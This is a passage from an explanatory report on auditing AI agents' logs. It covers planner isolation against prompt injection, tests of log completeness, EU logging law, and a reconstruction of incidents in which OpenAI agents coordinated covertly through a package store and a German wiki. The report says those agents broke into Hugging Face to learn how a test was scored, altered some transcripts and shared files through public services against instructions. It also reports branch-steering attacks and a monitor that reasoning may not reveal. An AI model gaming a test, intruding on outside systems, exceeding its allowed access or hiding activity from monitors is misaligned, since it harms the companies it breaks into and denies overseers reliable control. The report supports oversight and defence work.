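Costa and colleagues found an example in their own results. A banking task told the agent to change the user's password if it saw a suspicious transaction. FIDES let the planner read the dates and amounts but hid the description, which an attacker could have written. The planner saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The benchmark scored this as a success, and no policy blocked the change. In another case, the description might have shown that the large payment was rent.

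The quarantined model can also fail without the planner detecting it. Hostile text in an email could cause it to return an empty summary, which the planner would pass on without reading. If the expense assistant worked this way, its planner would never see the euro sign on a receipt whose amount the checking program had treated as dollars.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a complete program for a task without seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on the OSWorld benchmark. But an attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The quarantined model then identifies it as a cookie notice, and the program runs its branch for closing cookie notices, which clicks on the advertisement.

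In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), such tricks succeeded in 87.8% of 74 attacks on the blind planner, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent. The blind planner had none of CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to write for a click at a point on a screen. Here too, a check outside the model worked. When the researchers fixed in advance which destinations each branch could reach, no attack succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of its performance on harmless tasks.

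### What the interpreter's log offers an auditor

Keeping outside data from the planner can give the auditor a much better record. In an ordinary transcript, anything in the context might have influenced the next action, and nobody can separate the causes afterwards. CaMeL's planner finishes its program before any outside data arrives, so the data can't have changed the program. The interpreter handles every value and check, so it can log them all. If the reminder went to a strange address, an auditor could trace `address` back to `mail`, read the email and see the result of the policy check.

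Commercial software has begun to offer part of this. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES, an experimental part of its Agent Framework that records the labels and policy decisions for each call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) goes further in handling exceptions. A call that fails a policy on releasing data can run only with a ruling for that exact call, and the ruling goes in the log. An auditor could list every exception and who or what granted it, and this list would be far shorter than the transcript.

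The log is reliable only if its labels are correct. In Microsoft's framework, a tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public, so the log could mark an attacker's text as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default, and it probably should. The builder also needs to save the contents of the variables, because otherwise the auditor gets a complete chain of names and decisions without the data they refer to.

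### What the law requires a company to keep

The EU AI Act will make some logs compulsory. The dates are set by an amendment that the law firm Cooley cites as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The logging articles are in the part of chapter III that applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

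Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

The articles' wording about control matters for off-transcript paths because a company that uses somebody else's chat client and tool server may control very little of the record, and so may have little to keep. The articles also concern events, and for most systems they don't require the full contents of every message. An entry recording that a user approved batch B31, with a pointer to a restricted copy, fits those terms fairly well.

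The expense assistant is probably not a high-risk system. But Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, so a company that used the lists of mismatched receipts to rate its staff might bring the assistant within the Act.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. People can ask to see their data and, in many cases, have it erased. A legal duty to keep a record can override an erasure request, but only for the data the duty covers. The regulation still applies to a log whose names have been replaced with hashes if somebody at the company can connect the hashes to people.

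### Retention and zero-retention contracts

A provider's own copy may not last as long as an investigator needs. Magic Mirror Security, a vendor that has summarised OpenAI's terms, reports that OpenAI keeps screenshots and action logs from ChatGPT's agent until the user deletes the chat, then removes them within 90 days. A user with something to hide can therefore have these records removed by deleting the chat. Administrators control retention on business accounts, and OpenAI gives its Enterprise and Edu customers logs and metadata for audits through a separate compliance service.

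OpenAI keeps API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, unless the customer has a zero-retention agreement. Such an agreement leaves fewer copies that someone could steal or a court could demand. But OpenAI then can't review that customer's traffic from last week if it learns of a new kind of misuse.

Zero retention at the provider doesn't stop the customer from keeping its own log, which matters more when it is the only one. The exception is a tool that runs on the provider's servers, because once a program discards the tool's results, there may be no copy anywhere. A customer that needs both zero retention and a full record should run such tools itself.

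### Privacy against oversight

Somebody could steal any copy of an employee's medical receipt or use it for another purpose. The employee would bear the harm, while the company benefits from keeping the copy. The employee often has no say in whether the copy is kept, and most logged receipts will never help an investigation. Logs also pick up things that nobody meant to record. In *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents*, a Codex user says the agent failed to capture one window, then captured the whole desktop without asking. The screenshot, which showed an unrelated private browser window, went into the transcript. The user found it only by scrolling past at the right moment, then had to file a formal request to have it deleted. This is one person's account, but anyone who lets an agent take screenshots runs the same risk.

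One argument for keeping records longer is that nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. If Anthropic had deleted its evaluation transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence of Claude's April break-in before anyone looked for it. A six-month limit would have preserved that evidence, but not the transcripts of the January incident. The organisations that Claude broke into deserved as much protection as anyone whose data was in the logs, and they depended on records they didn't know existed.

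Those incidents provide the stronger argument on whether to keep a record at all, because a company can limit who reads a record but can't recover one it never kept. They don't justify letting many people read the contents, or storing passwords, whose values wouldn't have helped anyone investigate. For the expense assistant, a sensible policy would keep the list of events for as long as the accountants need it. The company could delete the receipts and rows after about a year, unless somebody has opened an investigation. Two people, at least one of them outside the finance team, should have to agree before anyone opens the stored copy.

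## Testing whether the record is complete

After setting up its logs, a company still has to test whether they record what they should. The tester needs a list of the system's paths, a test account with invented claims, and permission to search every log. The four tests below work best in this order, because a team that starts by comparing totals can spend days on a mismatch that it could have traced to one missing logger in minutes by using a marker.

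### Send a marker down every path

The tester puts a unique, harmless string, such as the merchant name Quillfern-7Q2K, into some data and then searches every log for it. Security researchers call such a string a canary and mostly use it to find leaks. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) planted marked credentials in agents' workspaces and searched nine output channels, including the agents' replies, outbound messages, memory and gateway log. A tester checking whether logs are complete usually hopes to find the marker in them.

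Each path needs its own marker so that the tester can tell which path a marker took. A tool result needs three markers, one each in `content`, `structuredContent` and `_meta`, because hosts treat these fields differently. Before sending anything, the tester writes down where each marker should appear.

| Where the tester puts the marker | Where it should appear | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
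| A row that the server sends only to the widget | The server's restricted copy | The transcript contains it, so the rows went further than intended |
| A note typed into the widget while editing a claim | The server's log and the database's change history | Only the current claims table contains it |
| A receipt that the checking program reads and discards | The harness's message history | No log contains it |
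| The host name of a test site that the helper script contacts | The network log | The test site recorded a visit, but no company log did |

The last marker goes in the host name because encryption usually hides the rest of a web request from a network log.

A tester should check why a marker is missing before counting it as a failure. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose using markers to trace a harmful agent to an account with its model's vendor. They warn that speech recognition, text extraction from web pages and compaction can all destroy a marker that relies on an exact string. If a log stores only a hash and a pointer to the full copy, the tester has to search that copy for the marker.

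Exact search is also a poor way to show that data didn't reach a given place. In a test in *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), it raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks, because agents had paraphrased most of the private facts. Finding the marker in a log shows that the logger works on that path, but the model may have used the data even if the marker is missing from its reply.

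The tester should also run the markers while something is broken, since logging often fails under strain. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run this way, injecting 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, frozen processes and full storage. Every request had a unique identifier, and a checker outside the service compared the answers clients received with the service's log. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision a client had received.

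A result like that is convincing only if the checker can detect a loss, so Shaw also ran a weakened version whose database confirmed entries before writing them to disk. Crashes in that version lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs. The checker detected these losses, although every hash chain still verified.

The expense assistant's builder can apply both ideas with little effort. Stopping the log collector halfway through the marker test shows whether entries survive an outage. Deleting one entry from a copy of a log shows whether the team's comparison script detects the gap. If it doesn't, the script's earlier clean results are not evidence that the logs were complete.

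### Match entries between logs with different owners

The marker test shows that a log can record a path, but not that it always does. To check whether it does, the tester compares two logs kept by different parties over the same period of ordinary use, such as a week of approvals in the host's log and in the database's change history.

Comparing totals is a quick first check. If the host has 1,204 approvals and the database has 1,198, the difference needs explaining. Equal totals are much weaker evidence, because a duplicate can cancel out a missing entry. In Shaw's tests, 65 calls were recorded twice, once by a client that had stopped waiting and once by the service, which had continued.

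The tester should therefore match individual entries by identifier in both directions. Looking up each host log entry in the database can reveal entries for changes that never happened, and looking up each database change in the host's log can reveal events that the log missed. Financial auditors call the first check a test of occurrence and the second a test of completeness, as Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The log may have dropped one, or a person may have used the same account, so the extra email doesn't yet prove that the log is incomplete.

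Some mismatches are legitimate. During Shaw's faults, the service recorded 287 decisions on requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions reached the client after its deadline. Those entries accurately record decisions, but they don't show that the actions took place.

The team should list the permitted differences before it looks at the data, or it may explain away real gaps. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the harness's own record with a log kept outside the harness, which covered everything that passed between harness and model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, their check for false entries flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they added exceptions based on the results, it flagged one. That improvement could have come from fitting the rules to the data, so they froze the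 rules and tested them on new runs with a different model. The check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, and the full comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations.

The same comparison exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, requested another and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In the final test, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs had records that looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made, either for this reason or for one other.

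A company can make a similar comparison by sending model requests through a logging proxy. The provider may also hold a copy that the company can't edit. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in their final test, and the copies matched their own log exactly. This check confirms what the harness and model exchanged, but it doesn't cover a widget's clicks.

### Start from events outside the agent's logs

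A path that nobody put on the list gets no marker and may appear in neither of the two logs. The third test therefore starts from events, such as payments at the bank or emails at the mail gateway. The tester draws a random sample of those attributed to the agent and tries to find each one in the transcript.

The tester must decide in advance what counts as finding an event. For example, the line "240 claims ready for review" doesn't record that somebody changed claim 112 to $19. The expense assistant will do badly if the test uses only the transcript, because most clicks in the widget will count as misses. That result is useful to anyone who relies on the transcript, but the company should also test its joined logs, which ought to do much better.

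Suppose the tester finds all 100 events. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of drawing 100 events with no misses is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of events gives nearly the same answer. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. Some software gives 3.6% for the same sample, because, as GraphPad explains, it leaves a 2.5% chance that the true rate is higher, instead of 5%.

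With five misses in a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. At a true rate of 1.6%, a sample of that size would contain five or more misses only 2.5% of the time, and at 11.3%, it would contain five or fewer 2.5% of the time.

| Events sampled | Misses | Miss rate, with 95% confidence | Missing from 20,000 events a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Below 3% | Up to about 600 |
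| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | About 330 to 2,260 |
| 300 | 0 | Below 1% | Up to about 200 |
| 3,000 | 0 | Below 0.1% | Up to about 20 |

Finding all 100 sampled events in the record is therefore weak evidence of completeness when a single unrecorded payment would matter. The evidence may be even weaker for a particular path. If only three of the 100 events came from the widget, finding all three is consistent with a widget miss rate of up to 63%. The tester should draw a separate sample for each path that matters and spread each sample over the whole period, because an outage can remove an entire afternoon of records.

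The features that misses share usually matter more than the miss rate. If five misses all came from the phone app, for example, there is probably a fault that somebody can fix that day.

### Estimate what both logs missed

If a reliable counter numbers every event, the tester can look for gaps in the numbers. Otherwise, the tester can use the overlap between two logs to estimate how many events neither recorded.

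Suppose the host's log holds 900 events, the server's log holds 800, and 760 are in both. The host alone has 140 and the server alone has 40, so together they hold 940 different events. Let N be the true total. The server recorded 760 of the host's 900 events, or 84.4%. If the server was equally likely to record an event whether or not the host did, it also recorded 84.4% of all events:

800 / N = 760 / 900

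N = 900 × 800 / 760 ≈ 947

About seven events are therefore in neither log. Biologists use the same formula, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, to estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some of the animals. A standard formula for chance error gives a range of about 941 to 953 total events, so between one and 13 are missing from both logs.

That range assumes the two logs miss events independently and the tester has matched their entries correctly. If the tester fails to match 20 events that appear in both logs, the overlap falls to 740 and the estimate of missing events rises from seven to 13. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) says nobody can verify independence from the two lists alone, so the assumption depends on how the lists were designed.

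A path that both logs miss breaks the assumption completely. Suppose the helper script also made 200 requests that neither log could record. The true total would be about 1,147, but the counts of 900, 800 and 760 would not change, so the estimate would still be 947. The tester would report seven missing events when there were 207. If M of the N events have no chance of entering either log, the formula estimates N − M, however large M is.

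A shared fault has a similar effect. When one outage makes both logs lose the same events, the remaining records match more closely, so the logs look more complete than they are.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how well the total number of actions can be estimated from AI agents' logs. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the two services that carried the logs. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and a separate program kept the true count. When the estimate used only the two activity logs, its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and it was on average 54 actions too low. Theodoro then treated the two logs as one list and compared it with the final state of the data. The interval from this method contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs, with a typical error of about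 four actions.

The test was hard for the first method because the experiment always stopped both services together. The second figure is slightly favorable because Theodoro had excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs, mostly for timing problems. Even if all 23 count as failures, the second method did far better than the first. For the expense assistant, this suggests comparing the host's and server's combined entries with the database, especially if both logs pass through one collector. The database's change history would be better for this than its final state, which doesn't show changes that someone later reversed.

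The estimate doesn't show when its assumption has failed. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before. A low estimate should therefore come with a list of everything the two logs share, such as a collector, a disk or a filter.

### When to test again

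A result applies only to the versions the team tested. Four kinds of change call for a new test.

| Change | What may break | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| Host, including its phone and web versions | Which fields reach the model, and whether context updates arrive | The three markers in a tool result, on every version that staff use |
| Model | How many calls it makes at once, and how often it uses programs | The comparison between model traffic and the harness's record |
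| Protocol version | The identifiers that connect the logs | One click, followed through every log |
| Tool or widget | The list of paths itself | The full marker test |

Teams are most likely to skip the test after changing the model, because the logging code hasn't changed. But SWE-agent's gap appeared when the model sent several calls in one reply, and a new model might do that far more often than the old one.

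New tools can change an agent's behaviour more than developers expect. Theodoro gave an agent a tool that could run many operations in one call, and predicted that the agent would use it for 5% to 30% of its actions. The agent used it for 86%, and no log recorded those operations individually.

Vendors can also change hosted products without telling the customer. A company can run an invented claim with fresh markers through the test account every night, and alert somebody if an expected entry is missing the next morning. It could leave the larger sample until one of the four changes occurs, or until the end of each quarter.

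### What an outside assessor should ask to see

An assessor can't test "every action is logged" until the company makes it more precise. Zhao requires a claim to name the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The assessor and company should agree on these before anyone opens a log. The assessor can then ask for:

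- the list of paths, with the log that covers each one
- the marker results, with the software versions and the outcome of the deliberate deletion
- every unmatched entry from the comparison of logs, with its explanation
- the source of the random sample, how the company drew it, and the misses on each path
- the figures behind any two-log estimate, and what the two logs share.

The assessor should repeat some of this work with a new marker and a fresh sample, since the company could have prepared for the old ones. The assessor can also ask for more data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on the Hugging Face break-in after the investigators pointed out gaps in an earlier set.

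A staged run can show whether the record omits particular kinds of event. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval. A record that shows only the final email omits the first attempt, the failed check, the change and the approval. The paper proposes measuring the share of such phases that the record covers. To calculate that share, the assessor has to know which phases occurred, so the measure works best on a run that the assessor has planned.

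The assessor can use the same run to test the company's list of paths, by recording the machine's system calls and network connections and looking for any destination that isn't on the list. Theodoro provides a tool that checks a map of a system's logs for weaknesses, such as logs that all travel through one pipeline, but the tool can't verify that the map is accurate.

One confirmed omission refutes a claim that the log is complete. But Zhao proves, under a simple model, that no rule can reliably confirm the claim using only records that the audited party writes, even if they are signed. If no independent record exists, the assessor should report that the claim is undecidable and name the record that would have settled it.

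## Reconstructing an incident from partial records

An investigator who arrives after an incident has to work with whatever the logs recorded, and can't plant markers or stage a run. The best-documented case so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their full reasoning, but no single transcript contained the full account. Three outside investigators therefore spent six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 worth of model use working out what the agents had done.

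### An exchange that no transcript held

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated. But they all installed software packages from the same internal store, which ran Artifactory, and they began leaving each other messages there. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

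Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents were looking for a way to cheat, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the test was scored.

Each transcript held what one agent had posted and read. If an agent asked a question and another answered two hours later, the first agent's transcript contained the answer only if that agent looked again. Someone reading that transcript couldn't tell how many other agents had seen the question.

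The store had the whole exchange but not the reasons behind it. The messages were terse and full of abbreviations, and the investigators found them hard to follow without knowing what the writer had been doing. The names on the messages were also unreliable, because agents chose their own names and one admitted to posting as another by mistake. The investigators weren't confident that a name usually belonged to a single agent until they could match messages to a nearly complete set of transcripts.

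### What OpenAI noticed and missed

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI's report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
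| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked out the store, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the store offline, built a new one and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents began exchanging messages in the new store | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
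| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service | OpenAI told Hugging Face |

OpenAI says that, in early July, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet by its own account, responders had identified the message board on 27 June, more than a week earlier. Both statements can be true if the people on call knew and the leaders didn't. In that case, the most damaging failure was in passing on what the staff had already found, and a fuller transcript wouldn't have helped. OpenAI doesn't say what the on-call staff wrote down or whom they told, so nobody outside the company can check this.

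Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the same report that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI uses milder wording but concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The rebuilt store started empty. OpenAI says it preserved the old store's data, but METR's team saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and none of the messages from the ten days before it. The independent account therefore covers the attack well but has very little about the missed warnings.

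Neither company could have made the connection from its own records alone. When OpenAI sent the credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's store and the same account on the outside service.

### Joining the transcripts to the store

Two of the investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They received about 1.2 million entries from the store, all beginning with the characters that agents used to mark their messages. Most were fragments of files that agents had split across entries to make them fit. When reassembled, the entries made up about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

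The transcripts were harder to collect. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To check whether these were enough, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the store and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

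Searching for signs of the intrusion had therefore missed most of it. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym run in the period that mentioned the part of the store where the messages were. This found 1,196 transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300 with the earlier ones. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages and had AI agents search every transcript for the action that wrote each message.

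| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

From this, METR estimates that agents in the set produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone means the second figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on the running time agents lost when their containers reset, put the loss from resets at 3–4%, which is consistent with this.

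The search could reveal missing transcripts because it started from the store. The investigators also compiled a list of messages from the transcripts, which contained about 110,000, far more than the store held. They attribute the excess mainly to messages that agents had tried and failed to post. An investigator with only the transcripts could easily have counted those as sent.

The coverage figures apply only to the main message board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory. Agents also passed some files through outside services, which METR believes carried a small minority of the traffic.

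### Lost hours and missing times

The six messages that the investigators could trace only to an agent show where the transcripts had gaps. Three appeared in the store between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, so some transcripts probably stop too early. Two more were posted during periods that a container reset later erased from the transcript. The reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier point, but the messages stayed in the store. One agent later found its own messages and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them.

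About 7% of the transcripts also contained some entries that agents had altered, in what appear to have been small tests.

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover them in the time available. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They assumed the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 40 steps later, 10:20, they would date the tenth step to 10:05. But if the first step had been a 15-minute wait, the tenth would have happened at about 10:16.

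To measure such errors, they hid each known time in turn and estimated it from the others. Across about 139,000 estimates, the typical error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so this test mostly covers stretches where times are easy to estimate.

OpenAI's report provides a rough check on METR's times for the main events. METR dates the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to around 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI dates it to 09:41. METR and OpenAI respectively give 04:40 and 04:38 the next morning for the first data taken from a Hugging Face server, and about 16:00 and 16:07 for the first command run on one. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details. The two reports also differ on how many credentials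 the agent found, with METR reporting two and OpenAI 14.

### AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

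The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under an innocent description. The analyst's write-up didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

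GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but say they can't rule it out. Anthropic had similar problems in its own reviews, when an AI search missed a set of transcripts and a monitor treated what a model had written as true.

This makes some of METR's findings much firmer than others. The number of messages comes from the store, and the sample of 100 directly tests the coverage. But the finding that no agent tried to alert a human rests on one automated sweep of the transcripts. The sweep returned ten cases of agents considering the idea. The investigators judged three to six of them to be real, and nobody knows how many the sweep missed.

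The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI chose the dates, could redact the report and no longer let anyone question the research model behind most of the attack. The investigation did not cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thinks a genuinely independent investigation is impossible on such terms.

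That's a fair description of the scope, but the sampling gave the investigators some independence within it. They could use the messages to show that the first set of transcripts was inadequate without relying on anything OpenAI said about the transcripts. To hide part of such an incident, a company would have to withhold or edit the store as well.

### The wiki that outsiders found

In September 2026, another group had the opposite problem, with all of the messages but none of the transcripts. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective searched the public internet for traces of AI agents and found that agents had been swapping answers and tips for test tasks on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the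 researchers found roughly 17,000 posts.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that the posts began on 24 May and that a moderator noticed and cleaned up what looked like spam on 2 June. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July. The wiki keeps an edit history, which the researchers used to rebuild the pages despite the moderator's deletions. They also published their data, so anyone can check their counts, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with the transcripts METR used.

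The researchers still had to establish whose agents these were. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which is weak evidence because anyone can pick a name. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers found better evidence in the network records: related traffic from ChatGPT's web-fetching service and visits from addresses associated with OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

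The wiki couldn't show what instructions the agents had or how they chose this site. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look, but leaves the question open. A handful of transcripts could probably settle it. A year earlier, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had warned that incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive but useful records such as an agent's reasoning and browser history.

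It's also unclear when OpenAI found out about the activity, since OpenAI didn't say in its statement. Nolan reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew about one improvised message board days before the alert of 27 June led responders to another. But the runs may have finished on their own, and an address in an access log doesn't show whether a person was behind the visit. A record of who stopped the runs, and why, would answer the question.

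In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already shared, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Days later, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported more affected sites. Searching the transcripts for one known message board might miss agents that used only another.

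### Files passed through public services

OpenAI disclosed two smaller cases on 16 September, which Bühler and colleagues summarise. One is the agent that uploaded data to a paste site to get a link it could cite. In the other, several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had instructions to use only local files. A fault prevented them from opening what the others had saved, so they shared the spreadsheet through a temporary file host on the public internet.

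These cases leave different evidence. A single agent carried out the paste-site upload, so its transcript could contain both the action and the reason, unless the upload was buried in a script and visible only through system-call recording. With the spreadsheet, one transcript would show an upload and another a download, linked only by the file's web address, and each would look fairly harmless alone. A temporary host also deletes its copy, so an investigator a month later may be unable to establish what the agents shared unless the harness saved the file. In both cases, only the outside service could have a record of whether a stranger had downloaded the file in the meantime.

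### OpenAI's changes and the claim about its monitor

OpenAI's report describes several changes to its monitoring. Before the incident, monitors that read a model's reasoning along with its actions mainly covered the coding agents used by OpenAI's staff. OpenAI has since extended them to training and evaluation runs of its leading models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It is also adding sensors on machines to detect events such as a program gaining extra privileges, and standardizing the basic information that every research environment records about accounts, networks and the systems that control them. Other additions include decoy tripwires, automated tests of whether the controls work, and overlapping alerts for attempts to get around the network restrictions.

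The report doesn't say that any of these compares what different runs leave in a shared service. A monitor that reads one run at a time could detect an agent's excitement at finding a message board, but it wouldn't show that a thousand other agents were using it.

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". It gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible. In OpenAI's table of events, the first message in the rebuilt store dates from 16:01 on 8 July, and the first data came out of Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. The monitor could have taken about 36 hours from that first message to raise the alarm and still have done so a day before the data came out. The agents also wrote openly about the message board in their reasoning throughout.

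To test the claim, OpenAI could fix the monitor's version and alert threshold, then run it on the July transcripts in their original order, mixed with ordinary runs from the same days. The results should include the time of the first correct alert and the number of false alarms before it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, so even one false alarm per thousand runs would have paged staff dozens of times, and they might have stopped taking the alerts seriously. The missing timestamps shouldn't matter much, since most of METR's estimates are accurate to within minutes and the claim concerns a whole day.

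A second test should use cases that weren't used to design the monitor. OpenAI says hindsight has improved its retrospective searches for the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If hindsight also improved the deployed monitor, success on the July transcripts would prove little. The wiki runs would be a better test, provided OpenAI hasn't tuned the monitor on those too.

The staff need testing as much as the monitor does. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. The alert of 27 June was genuine, and staff let the run continue even after they worked out what the agents were doing. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between runs, and these address the June mistake more directly. A fair test would give on-call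 staff the June evidence without the ending and see whether they stop the run. It would need people who don't recognise the case, who may be hard to find at OpenAI.

Even good results might not carry over to newer models. Nolan reports that OpenAI's evaluations of a later model, Astra, found that its reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. The sensors and the common baseline don't depend on the reasoning, so they would matter more for such a model.

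### An order of work for investigators

The July investigation suggests an order of work that would also suit a much smaller case, such as a batch of expense claims paid at the wrong amounts.

1. **Copy the shared places first.** Stores, databases and file hosts can change or expire while people are still reading transcripts. OpenAI's copy of the messages dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages, but can't exclude it.
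2. **Ask outside parties to keep their logs, and swap identifiers with them.** A credential, account name or batch number that appears in two organisations' records can link them within hours.
3. **Collect the human records.** Alerts, tickets and shift notes show who knew what, and staff often treat them as less important than the technical logs.
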